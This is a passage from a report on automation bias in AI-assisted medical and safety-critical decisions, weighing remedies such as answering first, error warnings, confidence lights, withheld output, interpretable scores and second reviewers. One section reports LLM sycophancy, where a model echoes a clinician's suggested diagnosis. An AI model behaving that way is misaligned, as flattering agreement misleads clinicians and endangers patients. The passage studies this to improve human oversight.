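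Staff who feel tricked by planted errors may stop trusting both the software and their managers. Hospitals could avoid most of the deception by telling staff that some errors are planted without saying which ones, as airports do with the false threats they show to screeners. A planted error in a live record could lead to a wrong prescription, so hospitals should use closed cases or reveal the error before anyone can act on it. Feedback can also make people less careful. A screener who learns that an alarm was false may assume that the rest of the bag is safe, and a physician who has just caught a planted error might relax about the next case.

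People may behave differently when they know that somebody is watching and errors are unusually common. This is the hardest objection to answer, and it applies to the clinical experiments too. Invented errors can also look artificial. According to Buser and colleagues, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners judged about a third of the false threats at one airport to be unrealistic. Using the system's own past mistakes would avoid most artificial errors, but operators would still be more alert than on an ordinary shift.

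Most of these differences make the test easier than real work, so a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. Physicians who miss half the seeded errors in a quiet room, after being warned that errors are present, are unlikely to do better on a night shift. Even those who catch nearly all of them may miss errors on the ward. Airports therefore also run covert tests. A hospital could do something similar by reviewing a sample of cases in which the software later proved wrong and checking whether the physician had followed it. Such a review can measure how often harmful advice gets through. In one hospital deployment cited by Chen and colleagues, 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations had reached the final clinical notes.

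## What helps when operators cannot validate explanations?

A hospital may find that its physicians miss half the errors planted in a test, or that nobody on staff can tell whether a heat map accurately reflects how the model works. It can change how physicians use the software, what the software shows them, the software itself, or who makes the decision. Asking people to think harder about the AI's advice has had mixed results. Giving them information that does not depend on the explanation, such as a second opinion or another test, looks more promising, but few good experiments have tested this.

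### Answering first and other forcing tasks

A cognitive forcing function is a step that stops people from accepting advice automatically. The most common one makes them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues recommend this for clinicians, though they base the recommendation on weak evidence.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three forcing functions on 199 people recruited online. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals, with help from a simulated AI that identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had one of the three forcing functions, which required them to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

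| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still did much worse than people without AI on meals where the advice was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The table implies a fall from about 72% to 67% on those meals. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that forcing reduces reliance on correct predictions.

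Cognitive forcing's 5-point loss in accuracy when the AI is right and 19-point gain when it is wrong roughly cancel out if the AI is wrong a quarter of the time. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and the two effects stayed the same, forcing would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 points. A hospital might accept that loss if the AI's errors were especially dangerous, but staff might object because the forcing tasks that reduce overreliance most are often the ones people find frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

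Forcing people to answer before they saw the AI's advice did not help in the most relevant medical experiment. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Half the participants had to answer before seeing the advice. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the wrong picture, as a further sign of malfunction.

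On the last ten recordings, participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Initial answers did not become less accurate as the AI got worse, so participants were giving up correct answers they had already written down. Only six of the 48 reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly.

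Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves more than the AI because they had been told in the instructions that it was 96% accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar pattern among 27 students solving visual puzzles. When the AI disagreed with an answer they had already written down, students still switched 82% of the time if they had been least confident in it, compared with 36% if they had been most confident.

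This may also explain why forcing worked better with meals. Each meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrates than the rest, so people who stopped to look could often find it. A doctor who is unsure about a heart murmur may be just as unsure after listening again. Psychiatric risk is also hard to judge. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing tasks did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on decisions about patients' risk of violence.

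A longer reflection task asks people to explain their reasoning and then lets an LLM comment on it. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, tried this with 21 people choosing investments. The results were slightly better than with direct recommendations, but the task took more mental effort, and participants were evenly split on which they preferred. A portfolio has no single right answer, so the study is weak evidence about whether the task helps people catch errors.

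### Warnings about AI error

Warnings take less effort than forcing tasks and seem to do less damage when the AI is right. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments with the invented tissue samples described earlier, in which the AI always mislabelled one kind of sample. Students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of those samples while using it, compared with 20% for students told that it was right 80% of the time and 13% for those told that it was wrong 20% of the time. The information made no apparent difference on the other samples.

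The paper recommends emphasising the AI's risk of error over its accuracy, but the difference between those two messages was not statistically significant. A vaguer warning, that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, also reduced errors in a second experiment. In the third experiment, people who received this warning still made more errors than people working without AI.

The students who received no information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate. Yet they followed its wrong advice most often. Evidently people can know roughly how often a system fails without recognising when it does. A general warning is also the same in every case, so physicians who see it 40 times a shift may stop reading it.

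### The traffic-light trial

A more specific warning produced the best result so far with doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six written cases to 72 physicians who had AI training. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on medical benchmarks, and a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning, and the group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016).

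According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) would each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Qazi and colleagues call this a behavioural nudge, meaning a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. The light also gives physicians a second opinion from three models. Unlike a general warning or a forcing task, a red light tells them something about the particular recommendation they are reading. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the light together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

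The 7.6-point gain is also an average over sound and flawed recommendations. If all of it came from the three flawed ones, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points. A similar rough calculation for the team's earlier trial puts the loss from flawed advice at about 28 points per affected case, so the nudge might recover about half of that loss. But some of the gain may instead have come from physicians using sound advice more confidently.

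The light may work less well on errors an LLM makes naturally. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so other models had a good chance of spotting them. If an unusual case misled all three models in the same way, the light could show green for a wrong diagnosis. A hospital should test such a light on its AI's own past mistakes.

Nudges can also fail when more clinics adopt them. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes prompts in electronic health records that encouraged doctors to follow a guideline for older patients with diabetes. Adherence rose by about 5 points in two pilot clinics, but the full trial showed no effect. The prompts did not concern AI errors, but a traffic light would compete for attention on the same crowded screens.

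### Confidence figures or no explanation

Removing a persuasive explanation may be better than trying to make people resist it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), LLM explanations led people to rely more on AI predictions but did not make them more accurate on average. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and persuasive explanations slowed people down.

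A confidence figure is shorter than an explanation and might be more useful. Cohen and colleagues compared the two in a study of 100 students solving visual pattern puzzles, in which the AI was right on six of ten. Students recovered from the AI's errors in 16.2% of cases when shown fluent LLM explanations and in 37.5% when shown the AI's probabilities for each option. The differences across formats narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), and the revised paper no longer draws a general conclusion from them.

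The ranking reversed when 80 students answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test, with LLM explanations leading to the most recoveries from AI errors and the highest accuracy. Cohen and colleagues offer two plausible reasons. Readers can compare a written argument directly with a written question, but a visual pattern is hard to describe in words. The LLM also often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on the logic questions, so its probabilities were little use for spotting errors.

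The same problem appeared in a trivia tournament where 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems (Gor, Sung and colleagues, *AI, Take the Wheel*, 2026). When the players and an AI disagreed, choosing the answer by the AI's stated confidence was hardly better than chance. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were more useful, and helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

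A hospital should show a confidence figure only after checking it against data from its own patients, which it can do in a silent run. Even an accurate display of the AI's uncertainty can have drawbacks. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, pharmacists who saw it were more likely to reject correctly filled medication that the AI had recommended accepting. Checking a bottle twice is usually better than dispensing the wrong drug, but it takes time away from other patients.

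### Source evidence

Software can also show the evidence for its answer without an argument. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 members of the public to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims or do more research. Everyone could open two source documents on the same screen. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

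Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, and the explanations made no significant difference to either figure. But people without a written explanation were much more likely to open all the documents (83%, against 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations). People seem to have read the explanation instead of some of the documents they could have checked it against.

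Since everyone had the documents, the experiment cannot show how much the evidence itself helped. Placing the documents on the same screen probably mattered, because people in earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time.

A sepsis tool could display the blood results and nursing notes it used, without interpreting them. This is harder for a chest X-ray, where most of the evidence is the image the physician is already looking at. Highlighting evidence is also safer when the software does not recommend an action. Reicherts and colleagues describe an aviation study in which pilots overrelied less on software that pointed out constraints at nearby airports than on software that recommended where to land.

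### Withholding uncertain output

To reduce harm from wrong answers, an AI system could hide the answers it is likely to get wrong, an approach called selective prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested it with 259 clinicians who treated patients with respiratory failure. The AI rated pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease separately. One group of clinicians saw every rating. For the other group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced only the wrong ratings.

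| For conditions the AI rated wrongly | No AI | Wrong rating shown | Wrong rating withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong ratings eliminated almost all the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed more conditions than they did without AI, and about as many as when they saw the wrong ratings. Jabbour and colleagues note that missed treatment may harm these patients more than unnecessary treatment, so the improvement in overall accuracy could be misleading.

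Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The remaining ratings may also have drawn their attention to the other diseases. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by only 2 among those who had. Experience with these tools might therefore help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

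The experiment made selective prediction look better than it would in practice, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which ratings to hide. The system therefore withheld every wrong rating and only a few correct ones. Real software has to rely on its own estimates of uncertainty and will display some of its confident mistakes. Clinicians might trust those mistakes even more if they believed that the software hid anything doubtful.

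One possible fix is to hide all three ratings when any of them is doubtful. In a wildlife conservation task that Jabbour and colleagues describe, people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and withholding it reduced the harm from wrong predictions. Nobody seems to have tested this with clinicians. In a control room, a blank where an overload warning might have appeared could also look like an all-clear, so the screen should show the dispatcher an instruction to run the full security check.

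### Interpretable models

An interpretable model avoids the faithfulness problem because its calculation is the explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for such models in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). Rudin distrusts post-hoc explanations for much the same reason as Afroogh and colleagues. She also argues that a carefully built simple model is usually as accurate as a complex one when the data are tables of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood results, so hospitals need not give up accuracy to understand the calculation.

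Rudin helped develop one such model, 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk of seizures in hospital patients from their brain-wave recordings and medical history. It adds up points for six findings, and a total of two points means a risk of about 27%. If a clinician discovers that a seizure listed in such a patient's history never happened, they can subtract its point and see that the risk is about 12%. This takes a few seconds, whereas the clinician with the doubtful thermometer could not use SHAP to find out how much the risk would change without the fever.

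Readable models can also expose faults that doctors are qualified to recognise. Rich Caruana and colleagues built one in 2015 to predict deaths from pneumonia, and it predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. Software that used this pattern to decide whom to send home could have killed people. Because the model scored asthma separately, its developers could correct that score without changing the rest.

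The main objection to simple models is that complex networks are usually more accurate on images and sound recordings. Rudin and colleagues have designed image networks that support a diagnosis by displaying similar patches from earlier images. A doctor can compare the patches, but nobody can read the calculation that rates them as similar. For data in tables, a hospital can test both kinds of model on its own patients to see which is more accurate. If the simple model is only slightly less accurate, being able to correct a wrong input may outweigh the difference.

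People may also fail to use what they can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The participants were not experts in apartment prices, and a neurologist might do better with six familiar findings. Even so, an interpretable model needs the same operator tests as any other.

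### A second reviewer

Hospitals already use second reviewers to catch human mistakes. In *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, one doctor describes a system in which an assistant and a senior physician both review the findings. The doctor sees this as protection against relying entirely on AI. The study did not measure how many errors the double review catches.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently misses 30% of the AI's errors, together they miss 9%. If the same convincing rationale misleads both, they could miss nearly 30%. The mammography experiment showed that seniority is not enough to prevent this. Sánchez notes that the supposed AI in that experiment was right on the first ten images, which established its credibility before the errors began.

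A second reviewer should examine the case before seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's, because another person's opinion can be as misleading as a machine's. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites an experiment in which wrong advice made physicians less accurate whether it was attributed to an AI or a radiologist. The paper also warns that a clinician who mentions a suspected diagnosis may steer an LLM towards it and then take its agreement as confirmation. It suggests asking the LLM a neutral question first, but this is untested.

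Having operators answer before they see the AI's answer may be more useful for deciding which cases need a specialist than for making operators resist the AI. In the earlier example of 100 test X-rays, the physicians' first answers differed from the software's on 41, and both were wrong on only three. If a radiologist reviewed those 41 and got 90% of them right, about 93 of the 100 answers would be correct, compared with 80 when the physicians decided alone. This works even if the physician would have deferred to the software, because the hospital acts on the disagreement before the physician can change their answer.

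The drawback is that a radiologist has to read every case where the physician and the software disagree. If the software were wrong on only 2% of ordinary X-rays and physicians' first answers were still right 73% of the time, the two would disagree on about 28 of every 100 cases. Many hospitals could not get that many specialist readings overnight.

### Independent tests and restricted use

An independent test is the most reliable remedy when one exists, because it checks the answer without relying on the AI. Ultrasound or CT can check some findings on a chest X-ray, and a dispatcher can simulate a switching action. These tests have their own errors and costs, and a CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation than an X-ray. A hospital could reserve further testing for patients whose treatment depends on the result.

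Where no test is available, the organisation can restrict the AI to outputs that people can check. An LLM could find every mention of a drug allergy in a long record and show the passages, without choosing the drug. X-ray software could move suspicious images to the front of the radiologist's queue. A false alarm would do little harm, although a patient whose disease the software missed might wait longer. But patients lose any benefit from advice that is accurate but impossible to check, and if the system has been thoroughly tested, that loss could outweigh the benefit of avoiding its errors.

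The trivia teams in Gor and colleagues' study could mute their AI teammates. Eight of the nine teams scored more points on average by muting, and together the teams captured 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have allowed. But 73% of their decisions to mute came later than they should have. These players quickly found out whether each answer was right, while most of the doctors listening to heart recordings never noticed that their AI had failed completely. A hospital should therefore monitor a system's results to decide when to suspend it, rather than wait for staff to complain.

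### What is practical in an emergency

None of these experiments tested operators in a real emergency, so the best way to judge each remedy is by how much work it leaves operators to do when they must decide.

| Remedy | Extra work during the emergency | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Forced wait or written reflection | 30 seconds to several minutes | No |
| Answering first | A few seconds | Only if recording the answer does not delay treatment |
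| Tested confidence figure or traffic light | A glance | Yes |
| Source evidence | Seconds for a blood result, minutes for a long record | Only if the evidence is short |
| Withheld output | None, but the operator decides alone | Only with a standard procedure to fall back on |
| Simple points score | Usually under a minute | Yes, if the findings are already known |
| Second reviewer | Minutes or longer | Only if one is already present |
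| Independent test | Seconds for some simulations, minutes for an ultrasound | Only if it is faster than the danger |
| Restricted use | None | Yes |

A check by a second person can suit one emergency and not another, because the time it takes varies. Two air traffic controllers who already work side by side can check each other within seconds, while a rural physician may wait an hour for a radiologist.

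Some emergencies leave no time for any check. The organisation has to decide in advance whether operators should follow the AI by default in these cases, based on its tested accuracy and the harm each kind of mistake would do. It can also prefer actions that are easy to reverse. A physician who suspects sepsis can give the first dose of antibiotics at once and stop them later if blood tests and a second examination suggest another cause.
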